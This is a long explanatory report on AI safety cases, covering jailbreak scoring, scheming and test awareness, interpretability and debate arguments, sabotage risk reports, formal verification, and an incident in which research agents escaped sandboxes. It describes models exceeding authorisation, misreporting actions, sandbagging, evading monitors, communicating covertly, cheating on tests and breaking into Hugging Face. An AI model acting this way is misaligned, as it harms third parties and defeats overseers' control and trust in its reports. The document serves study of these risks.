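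There was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how much capability the user gains beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for
- how much human effort it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily someone else could obtain the technique

A developer could use the scores in an attacker model, since they are relevant to the chance of success, the effort required and the number of people likely to try. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on a limit in these terms before release, they could have checked the Amazon report against it.

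### Stolen parameters, open weights and stronger attackers

The argument so far holds only if attackers use the developer's service and not a stolen copy of the model. Clymer and colleagues touch on theft in just one line, where they write that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. The AI Security Institute's principles do not cover theft. A frontier model that can carry out cyberattacks would be valuable to a hostile state, so its developer needs a separate argument about security. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI reports stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the parameters. Anyone who stole the parameters of Fable 5 would also have those of Mythos 5.

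In the worked example, if the same attackers had a stolen copy of the model, the expected number of added deaths would rise from 15 a year to 213. The overall expected number, allowing for the chance of this happening, would stay below 20 only if that chance were less than about 2.5% a year. This limit is too lenient, because a copy stolen one year could still be in circulation the next.

Releasing a model with open weights gives everyone the same access as someone who stole them, so the developer would have to argue that the model is unable to cause catastrophe or show that society can withstand the misuse. Clymer and colleagues mention arguments about society's resilience but don't include them in their safety case. A developer also can't control capabilities that spread through other companies' models, and ARI's *After Mythos* points out that safety cases don't cover these.

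A safety case built around novices gives little evidence about experts, even among attackers who use the service. A well-funded group could work for longer than the red team did, and a state may have more skilled people than the company can hire. Giving the red team inside knowledge makes up for some of this, but nobody knows how many months of an attacker's work that knowledge equals. The developer could instead argue that experts have little to gain from the model. Anthropic could hardly argue this for Mythos 5, because it judged that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

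## How can a developer show that a model will not cause harm of its own accord?

Safeguards against misuse offer much less protection if the model is misaligned and starts something harmful that nobody asked for. A developer can address that danger by relying on restrictions that would hold even if the model tried to get around them, or by arguing that the model is trustworthy. A trustworthy model would be safe even where the restrictions had a gap, but trustworthiness is very hard to test.

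### Why good behaviour in tests proves little

A developer can give a model chances to misbehave and see whether it takes them, but a dangerous model could pass this test. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) explains that a scheming model, which secretly pursues aims of its own, has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test and to wait for a better opportunity.

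A developer can at least fine-tune the model on correct solutions to counter sandbagging in capability tests. But training a model to behave well in tests does not show that it is trustworthy, because a scheming model could learn to do this as readily as a trustworthy one.

The value of a clean record depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose a developer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that its model is scheming, then runs 100 tests and sees no misbehaviour. Assume that a trustworthy model always passes and that a scheming model misbehaves in every test it mistakes for real use. If r is the share of tests that a scheming model recognises, then

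P(scheming | clean record) = 0.1 × r¹⁰⁰ / (0.1 × r¹⁰⁰ + 0.9)

At r = 90%, the clean record lowers the 10% to about 3 in a million. At r = 99%, the record lowers it only to about 4%, and at r = 100% it has no effect. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If they share a feature that reveals they are tests, a model that has learned to spot it will recognise them all, however many the developer adds.

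### Whether a model can scheme and whether it will

Balesni and colleagues split the risk from scheming into three factors:

P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

They think any numbers assigned to these factors today would very likely be badly calibrated, but the split shows which factor each piece of evidence affects. The third factor is low if the model is too weak to do great harm or if the developer's restrictions would stop it.

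To show that the first factor is low, the developer argues that the model cannot scheme. To scheme, a model must work out that someone with opposing goals controls whether it gets what it wants. It must then decide to play along for now, to escape or disable the oversight, or to change the other party's goals. Testers can give a model a goal and a strong incentive to scheme, and see whether it reasons this way. Balesni and colleagues distinguish models that can reason this way only in plain text, models that can disguise the reasoning in their text, and models that can do it without writing anything down. An observer can easily catch the reasoning only when it is in plain text.

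A developer can normally rule out deliberate underperformance on a test by arguing that the model is incapable of scheming. This argument is circular when the test is itself meant to show that the model is incapable of scheming. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues already thought that frontier models were close to being able to scheme, though only in ways that were still easy to oversee.

Balesni and colleagues propose two arguments for the second factor, trustworthiness. In the first, the developer tests the model in "honeypots", which are situations where a misaligned model would be tempted to misbehave and would seem able to get away with it. The developer shows that the model never misbehaves in them and that a monitor finds no sign that it was only pretending to be aligned. This argument is only as reliable as the monitor, and Balesni and colleagues think it would be impossible at present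 to monitor a model that can scheme without writing anything down. In the second argument, the developer shows that its training process had none of the properties that have led to scheming before. This requires researchers to know most of the properties that could lead to scheming, but they have had few examples to learn from. Balesni and colleagues treat both as supporting arguments because they consider the science of alignment too immature to support a safety case on its own.

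### Looking inside the model

In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of arguments for models at "ASL-4", a safety level that its policy had not yet defined. The hypothetical developer in the sketches cannot rule out that its model could sabotage the developer's work, hide its abilities or motives until release, or undermine the safety checks it is used for. The model might also sabotage the tests that the developer would normally use to check for these abilities.

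In the first sketch, the developer looks at the model's internal activity instead of its behaviour. Researchers can train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break this activity into separate patterns, or "features", some of which seem to match recognisable concepts. The developer lists concepts related to sabotage, such as deception and secret agendas, and uses a weaker model to find features that match them. People then sort these features by how concerning they are. A feature for deception is a moderate concern, because a single instance rarely does much harm. A feature for intending to carry out a harmful plan is a high concern, and if it becomes active while someone is using the model, the session ends. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

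The same tools might solve the problem of models recognising when they are being tested. The developer gives the model two versions of a test. At the start of one, the developer tells the model that this is a real conversation that nobody is monitoring, and at the start of the other, that this is a test. In both, the developer artificially strengthens features linked to treating a statement as true, so that the model should act as if it believed the opening statement. A model that had been hiding an ability should then do better in the version described as unmonitored.

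To show that the features are reliable, the developer builds three "model organisms", models deliberately trained to be misaligned. The features of concern must become active every time one of these models misbehaves and stay inactive in harmless situations, and switching them off must prevent the harm. A red team also tries to produce a misaligned model that passes the whole procedure. The developer never uses the features in training, because that could teach the model to suppress them.

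False alarms are one difficulty. Anthropic notes that a feature for harmful plans would probably activate when the model writes about Voldemort. If a company handles 10 million sessions a day and the feature activates by mistake in one in a million, the company would get ten false alarms a day. Under the sketch's rule, it would have to withdraw the model almost immediately.

Missing features are a worse problem, because the developer cannot see what its list lacks. Anthropic suggests finding the fewest training examples that can implant a hidden behaviour, then learning features from enough data to catch anything that rare. It warns that this might take an impractical amount of data. The model organisms don't solve this problem either, since real misalignment might arise in some other way and look different inside the model.

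In the second sketch, the developer assumes that the model may be hostile and relies on restricting its use and monitoring it with trusted models.

### Looking at what training rewards

The third sketch is about where those trusted models could come from. Before its final training, a language model can play many roles, some of them deceptive, and the final training might strengthen a deceptive one. The developer claims that its final training, which aimed to make the model helpful, harmless and honest, did not strengthen a deceptive role.

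A developer could run an experiment to test whether training discourages deception. The developer gives the model a private scratchpad that the reward system cannot access, and adjusts the model until it reasons deceptively in 10% to 90% of cases. A weaker model labels each scratchpad as deceptive or not. The developer then checks that honest answers receive higher rewards on average, that no kind of deception receives higher rewards than honesty, and that deception becomes rarer as training continues. If all three hold, training pushes the model away from deception.

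Anthropic lists three assumptions behind this and calls none of them watertight:

- The model was not consistently deceptive, in the tasks it will be used for, before the final training.
- If training rewards deception that the model works out silently, it also rewards deception that the model works out on the scratchpad.
- Any change that makes the model more deceptive in use would also show up during training.

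The last one seems the most doubtful. For example, training might make a model plan more, and that planning might turn into scheming only in situations that never came up in training. A model could also keep a small tendency that it had from the start. Anthropic argues that this may be tolerable in a grader, since a grader that deceives 1% of the time could change the results of a test by at most 1%.

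The argument's scope is also narrow. The sketch leaves out training on long tasks in mathematics and programming, where the reward depends on the outcome, because such training is harder to analyse. Anthropic expected that the best models would by then have had this training too. The sketch therefore covers a model that monitors or grades other models, but not the powerful model that the developer wants to sell. Anthropic itself believes that none of the three sketches fully succeeds.

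### Training for honesty through debate

Rewarding a model for honesty requires a judge who can recognise an honest answer, which is difficult when the model knows more than the judge. In a debate, a second model of similar ability helps the judge by pointing out flaws in the first model's answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, perhaps by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, doing what would take humans one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The developer then resets the data centre.

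In the version of debate that Buhl and colleagues have in mind, one copy of the model breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another copy estimates the probability that each is true. They go deeper into one claim at a time, until what is left is simple enough for a judge that imitates human judgement to assess. The game is meant to make honesty the winning strategy for both copies. Its rules should ensure that their answers are nearly always correct at equilibrium, when neither copy could gain by changing its strategy. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where a single game follows one of countless possible paths but is informative about all of them, because strong players consider the other paths when choosing their moves.

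The safety case has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the players close to equilibrium.
2. Close to equilibrium, the model is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, ε.
3. Further training during use keeps it from becoming much less accurate.
4. A model that is wrong so rarely cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Claim 1 has the largest gap. A model could avoid trying certain strategies, such as a good counterargument that it is hiding from people, so that training never rewards them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The developer would need evidence that the model is not doing this, and Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get it.

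Claim 2 is also uncertain. An argument can contain a flaw that neither player could find with a realistic amount of computation. The new version of debate is meant to make such arguments lose, but whether it does is not yet settled. The judges may also share biases that a debater could exploit. In experiments, debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when debaters and judges had about the same information.

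Claim 4 explains why errors have to stay rare. Nobody can tell which errors remain after training, so Buhl and colleagues assume that the model uses each one to do as much harm as it can. They give a limit on the total harm that, leaving out a constant factor, is

ρk√T + ρεT

Here ρ is the most harm a single action can do, k is the number of actions between rounds of retraining, and T is the total number of actions. The first term grows slowly, but the second grows in proportion to T, so over a long deployment the errors remaining after training matter most. If one action could cause a catastrophe, ρ is so large that the limit is useless, so the argument works only where a catastrophe would take many bad actions.

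Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and needs ten bad ones to sabotage a paper without the checks noticing. If errors are independent and ε is 0.1%, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in ten million. If ε is 1%, the chance is 54%. But there is no reason to expect a scheming model's errors to be independent. An average of 0.1% also fits a model that makes no errors in 999 runs and errs on every action in the thousandth, so the developer needs a limit on errors in each run as well as on the average.

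Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. They hope that such an argument could eventually cover early, carefully confined systems that do safety research, and that this research would help with the more dangerous systems that come later.

### Relying on an AI advisor

Those later systems might be too complex for people to assess. A developer could then defer to an AI advisor, but would have to show that the advisor is competent and honest.

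If people checked an advisor's past answers and found them correct, that would support the claim that it is competent. It would be weaker evidence of honesty, because an advisor could answer every checkable question truthfully and still lie about a more important one that people can't check. The developer could choose an advisor too weak to deceive anyone, but a weak advisor may miss the problems it is meant to find. Anthropic describes the same difficulty in its interpretability sketch, where interpreting the subtlest features might require a model strong enough to be a threat itself. The developer would then need another model to check that one.

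### The first cases for real models

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assesses the risk that Claude Opus 4 would, on its own initiative, do something that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues knew of no earlier document of this kind from any frontier developer. They called it a risk report because they were estimating the existing level of risk, while "safety case" might imply that the risk was below a limit set in advance. The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025).

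Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It based this on three general claims:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work. It still made mistakes in two-digit arithmetic and tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up.
- It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks. In one test it had to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, and when it reasoned in writing it could not avoid mentioning the side task.
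- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next. The evidence included an audit of its behaviour, monitoring of its use, and its similarity to earlier models.

Anthropic then went through nine pathways to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models or sabotaging safety research. It was least able to rule out that the model would leak confidential information to harm the company, which is the pathway furthest from a catastrophe. It did not put a number on the overall risk, because it did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on one.

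The first two claims are about inability, and the third is about trustworthiness. The first two also support the third, because a model that cannot plan or hide well is unlikely to fool an audit. Anthropic argued from the history of its models that Opus 4's weakness was real. Reliability had improved gradually, so a deceptive Opus 4 would have had to jump from the real unreliability of earlier models to high reliability, along with the ability and tendency to hide it.

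METR, the external reviewer, also concluded that the risk was low. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted text, sent Anthropic written questions and asked to interview staff who had not seen the company's answers. It had done only one interview by publication. One question was whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, since a model penalised for expressing bad intentions may simply stop writing them down. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

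METR objected to the argument about goals because Opus 4 might hide misaligned aims, or recognise a test, without any written reasoning. Neither is a complex task, so the audit could be less reliable than Anthropic claimed. METR also worried that Anthropic, by penalising the model whenever it was caught cheating on programming tasks, may have taught it to cheat more carefully. Anthropic had tested its auditing methods on deliberately misaligned models, but METR thought their misbehaviour was too frequent and too easy to trigger to show that auditors would catch subtler misbehaviour.

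METR accepted the conclusion anyway, largely because Opus 4 had limited abilities and because of experience with earlier models. The case therefore rested mostly on what the model could not do, so it will get weaker as models improve. Anthropic expected this and wrote that models in the near future might be able to subvert many of its alignment tests. It did not extend the report to the models that followed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with METR's review and said that Anthropic had changed its training to make models' written reasoning more faithful.

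### Later reports

In February 2026, Anthropic reached almost the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, calling the risk "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) agreed again, but with more reservations. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment. It also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It thought several of the smaller claims were weak without further experiments.

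METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is useful evidence about a released model, but a developer doesn't have it when deciding whether to release one. It is also weaker evidence if the model is scheming, because the model might have spent those weeks waiting to act.

METR has since begun to assess companies itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covering misalignment risk from the AI agents they use internally. Assessment by METR makes it less likely that a company's choice of evidence determines the result.

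Later in 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in its system card for Claude Opus 5 and "low" in the card for Claude Opus 5.5. If Anthropic still cannot agree on a probability, readers cannot tell whether it thinks the risk rose slightly or tenfold. The higher rating is some evidence, though, that the company does not simply copy its conclusion from one report to the next.

### Test awareness and monitorability

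Test awareness has become more common since the pilot report. Anthropic described the behaviour of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as a warning sign that models might become able to subvert its alignment tests. The suspicions that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced a year later fit this trend. Counts of such remarks miss any suspicion a model does not write down, so even a low count would not be reassuring. METR has recommended that Anthropic investigate test awareness and disguised reasoning more deeply.

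A developer that doubts its tests can fall back on monitorability, which is how reliably an observer can detect bad behaviour from a model's written reasoning and actions. Monitorability fell with GPT-6 Astra. This affects almost every argument above, because monitors check whether a model is pretending to be aligned in a honeypot, holding back in a capability test or reasoning deceptively on a scratchpad. According to Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI's guidelines for training new models include not training on their written reasoning and tracking how often they recognise tests. Not training on the reasoning should remove one reason for a model to disguise it, but the model may still leave out things that influence its actions.

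### Astra's simulated attacks

The AI Security Institute tested whether models would carry out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. GPT-6 Astra was more likely to do so than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

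The Institute stressed that the tests were simulated and that the models attacked no real system. The testers had also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are part of the normal service. A developer could therefore argue that the deployed system is safer than the one tested, but that argument would rest on safeguards. The figures are still evidence against a claim that the model itself can be trusted to stay within its assignment.

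Some of the increase from Sol to Astra could also come from attacks that Sol would have started but could not complete. The test required both the willingness to attack and the skill to finish, and Astra is a much better hacker. Another possibility is that a model recognised the simulation and assumed it was allowed to attack the targets. Neither explanation helps a trustworthiness argument much, because the developer would still have to show that the model can tell a simulation from a real network and would not attack the real one.

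### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in September after the model did poorly in the company's own alignment tests. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model was less honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

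Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. She said the model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up before finishing a task, but that it is difficult to train a model to persist through obstacles without also training it to exceed its limits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the decision to shelve it as normal business, saying the model would not have been good for users. Mowshowitz credited the company for announcing the decision openly, but expects the same problem to recur.

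The tests worked in this case because the model misbehaved where OpenAI could see it. A bad result is much stronger evidence than a good one, since a scheming model has a reason to fake good behaviour but little reason to fake bad. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI intends to find out what caused the decline and hopes to build later versions of GPT-6 by training the same underlying model further.

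When one of those versions passes, OpenAI will have to show whether the new training made the model more honest or just taught it to do well on the tests that its predecessor failed. In Anthropic's 2024 sketches, the hypothetical developer avoids training against any measurement that the safety case will later need. OpenAI could do the same by keeping some of its alignment tests away from the people who design the new training.

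## Could a mathematical proof guarantee that a model is harmless?

Tests cover only the situations that testers try, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. It also cannot be faked, because even the most intelligent system cannot prove a falsehood, as *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues. Formal verification uses such proofs to show that a computer system meets a precise requirement, and some researchers hope it can provide the guarantee that an ordinary safety case cannot.

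### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of designs with three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical definition of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, for the system in the world that the model describes.

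Developers who are unsure how the world works can use a set of world models, W. The verifier then has to establish that

P_w(the system violates the specification) ≤ δ for every w in W

where δ is the risk they accept. In a strict guarantee, δ is zero. But if none of the models in W fits the real world, the proof gives no protection, however sound its mathematics.

For a simple controller, engineers can write down all three parts. Suppose a controller has to keep a room between 18 and 22 degrees by reading a thermometer once a minute and switching a heater on or off. In the world model, the thermometer is wrong by at most 0.1 degrees, and the room warms steadily by 0.2 to 0.6 degrees a minute with the heater on and cools steadily by 0.1 to 0.5 with it off. The controller always heats when the reading is below 19, never heats when it is above 21, and may do either at readings in between.

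The room can cool only if the reading was at least 19, so the true temperature was at least 18.9, and a minute later it is at least 18.4. The room can warm only if the true temperature was at most 21.1, so a minute later it is at most 21.7. So a room that starts between 18.4 and 21.7 degrees stays in that range however long the controller runs. The controller could even be a neural network, since the proof depends on only two facts about it, how it responds to cold readings and how it responds to warm ones.

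If someone opens a window in January and the room loses 2 degrees a minute, the temperature may still fall below 18. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest checking the world model against observations while the system runs, and having a simpler backup controller take over if the two don't match. Switching the system off isn't always safe, for example when it is driving a car.

### How strong the guarantee has to be

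Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, and count only levels 8 to 10 as giving strong guarantees.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Runs tests, from improvised ones to randomly varied templates |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for inputs that make the system fail, at level 5 using its internal states as well |
| 6–7 | Searches in a way that would cover every input if it ran forever |
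| 8 | Searches in the same way, with a known limit on how much remains uncovered |
| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from 0 to 5. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, a set of causal models that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a model proved consistent with the laws of physics is at level 4. Specifications run from 0 to 7, with human judges who go by intuition at level 1 and a complete formal account of everything people might want at level 7. A high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another. For example, a level 10 proof that uses an uninspected simulator guarantees only what happens in that simulator.

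Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show what theory can add to testing. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for understanding a system before relying on it. But some bridges still fall, so the example supports claims of a measured and tolerable risk more than claims of a strict guarantee.

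### Provably compliant systems

Tegmark and Omohundro propose building the requirement for proof into computers. Their "provably compliant systems" include software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification, and hardware that runs only such software. AI would find useful algorithms and write the code and the proof, while people kept control of the specification. People would not need to trust the AI or understand its proof, because the program that checks the proof can be very small. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate its length at a few hundred lines of code.

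Tegmark and Omohundro would add a check at every stage to stop a terrorist from making a virus. A design program would not produce a design without a proof that the design was safe for people, and a DNA synthesiser would not operate without such a proof either. The law would require all makers of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in these checks, so even a stolen or open-weight model could not run without passing them. The plan therefore needs nearly worldwide adoption, including the replacement of chips that people already own.

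Tegmark and Omohundro think language models look "far too messy" to verify easily, so they hope to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They do not expect most of the deployed software to be neural networks. In a small example from Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI*, an automated tool turned a network's method for adding numbers into Python code, which the researchers then proved correct for all numbers. Nobody knows whether a frontier model's knowledge of language or biology could be rewritten in this way. If it could, the proof would apply only to the new program, so the developer would have to use that program in place of the original model.

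### A claim about biological weapons

To prove that no output of its frontier model contributes to a biological attack, a developer would first have to define "contributes", and nobody can define it precisely enough for a proof. The same paragraph about growing viruses may help a vaccine laboratory, a terrorist or neither, depending on who reads it and what they already know.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this difficulty for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Defining harm by its consequences would require a very detailed world model. The developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot itself believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. Or the developer could use a measurable substitute for harm, such as a list of forbidden genetic sequences. A verifier could work with a list, but the proof would cover only what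 was on it, and attackers would look for help with something else.

The world model fails next, because it would have to describe diseases, laboratories and readers. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics alone cannot settle whether a molecule is toxic to people, since the answer also depends on facts about human cells. For human behaviour, they suggest allowing for a range of possible actions and proving that the system is safe for all of them. That could work for a robot that has to avoid pedestrians whichever way they walk, but it works badly for advice. Some possible reader could use almost any helpful piece of biology in an attack, so only a model that never discussed biology would pass.

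The verifier would still have to cover every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to check one at a time. A proof would need some general fact about how the network works that rules out harmful answers to every prompt.

Proving that a machine an attacker would need cannot do certain things is much easier than proving that a model is harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that researchers could soon try to build DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine would block one step of some attacks, but it might still make a new pathogen that the proof did not cover.

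### Objections and replies

Many doubts about formal verification concern the world model. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to derive strong guarantees about the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

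(1 − ε)ⁿ

This reply is useful, but it requires an extremely accurate model. For a system that takes one step a second, this formula puts the risk below one in ten million a year only if ε is less than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. The true risk could be lower, since most errors in the model would not cause a catastrophe. But no experiment could confirm an error rate that small.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing for misuse, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while the verifier has to rule out all of them. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model these are at least written down, so a regulator can challenge them.

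*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate within known limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those limits. Goertzel's worry seems minor compared with the problem that no one can predict much about cells and people.

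Defining harm is difficult, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. They point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective. However, a developer can train a model towards a rough objective and correct the results later, while a proof from a rough specification gives false confidence from the start.

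A proof about software may also fail to cover the machine it runs on. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that cover the chips too, and sensors that erase secret keys if anyone tampers with the hardware. The people in charge can still undermine these protections. By Tegmark and Omohundro's own account, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years, so a proof that the lock opened only for the correct code would not have made it secure.

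The size of current networks is a further obstacle. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case. This does not rule out proofs for systems designed to be easy to verify, but nobody designs frontier models that way. Chip designers already use formal verification, but mostly on small parts of a chip, and they still test the whole design by simulation.

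In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as part of a portfolio of methods, but thinks many papers substantially overstate what it can do. Tegmark and Omohundro seem to do so when they claim that proof is the only path to controllable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues are more cautious and also recommend a portfolio.

### What researchers have built

Formal verification has taken a lot of labour, but it works well for some software. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, notes that verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. In a 2012–2017 programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, expert attackers failed to break verified flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter.

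AI is making proofs easier to produce. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general AI models succeeded in writing verified code 82% of the time in the best of three proof languages, 44% in the next and 27% in the worst. The benchmark supplied the specifications, so the scores do not show that AI can write good ones. In 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in the proof language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. But a program that never compressed anything would also have that property, so a user who wants smaller files needs a further specification.

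The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. A system called a "gatekeeper" would let the AI's outputs take effect only after verifying them. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine British teams would develop quantitative guarantees for AI used in such industries.

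The plan has since changed twice. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) said the agency had stopped a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, because ordinary frontier models would probably soon have many of the same abilities. ARIA later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Its *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure.

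In the current programme thesis, written in May 2026, Ammann gives up on an early international agreement to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers. ARIA had hoped that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but says progress has proved this hypothesis false. People can use an openly available model without going through a gatekeeper, so the gatekeeper can't protect anyone from it.

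The thesis also acknowledges that directly proving a neural network will keep a power grid stable may be infeasible, and proposes "neural certificates" instead. A certificate might be a mathematical function whose value, like energy in a physical system, must keep falling until the grid settles. AI searches for the function, and a small trusted program checks it. This could make large controllers verifiable, but engineers still have to define "stable", and defining "harmless" is far harder.

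### Proofs about what surrounds a model

A gatekeeper can give a strong guarantee about a model that nobody understands. Suppose a frontier model controls the heater in the earlier example, and a small program overrides it whenever the reading is below 19 or above 21. The same proof applies, even if the model is misaligned and tries to freeze the room. But the proof covers only the heater. If the model can also send email, it could do harm that way, and there is no comparable rule for harmless email.

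For a general-purpose model, proofs are therefore most useful for the lower-level claims in the harmlessness branch that concern ordinary software. A developer might prove that a firewall passes only permitted connections, or that nobody can log in to the servers holding the parameters without valid credentials. Such proofs would rule out some ways of stealing the parameters, but not all. The people who gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day it was announced used a contractor's credentials, so even a perfect proof that the system required valid credentials would not have kept them out.

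## Can a safety case cover a model during training and use inside the company?

Most proposals for AI safety cases concern the decision to release a model, but a model can do harm before then. During training it runs code and uses software tools. Testers then give it dangerous tasks, sometimes with its usual safeguards switched off, and employees may use it before any customer does. Some unreleased models may also be far more capable than the public ones, according to claims relayed in Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, which draws on Axios.

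In 2024, Buhl and colleagues wrote that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and they counted training and fine-tuning as development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is narrower. It applies to the company's released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk is that a model evades oversight.

Internal use can also reveal problems that pre-deployment tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case, in which a model trained for very long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, so the company paused access and built new tests from what it had learned.

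### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, the day after publishing that account, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. (An agent here is a running copy of a model that works through a task by itself with software tools.) The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a safety case for release would not have covered it.

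OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to May. OpenAI was then training several research models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. In many of the training environments, agents were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with each other. Some found ways to do both, and agents used an internal service as an unofficial message board. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May.

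An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the same service in early July did not know how significant it was. The security team fixed the flaws it knew about and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July, agents had a message board and internet access again.

The tests consisted of 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck looked for answers on outside services, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Many already had the correct answer by cheating, but wrongly reasoned that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. The attack therefore did not improve their scores.

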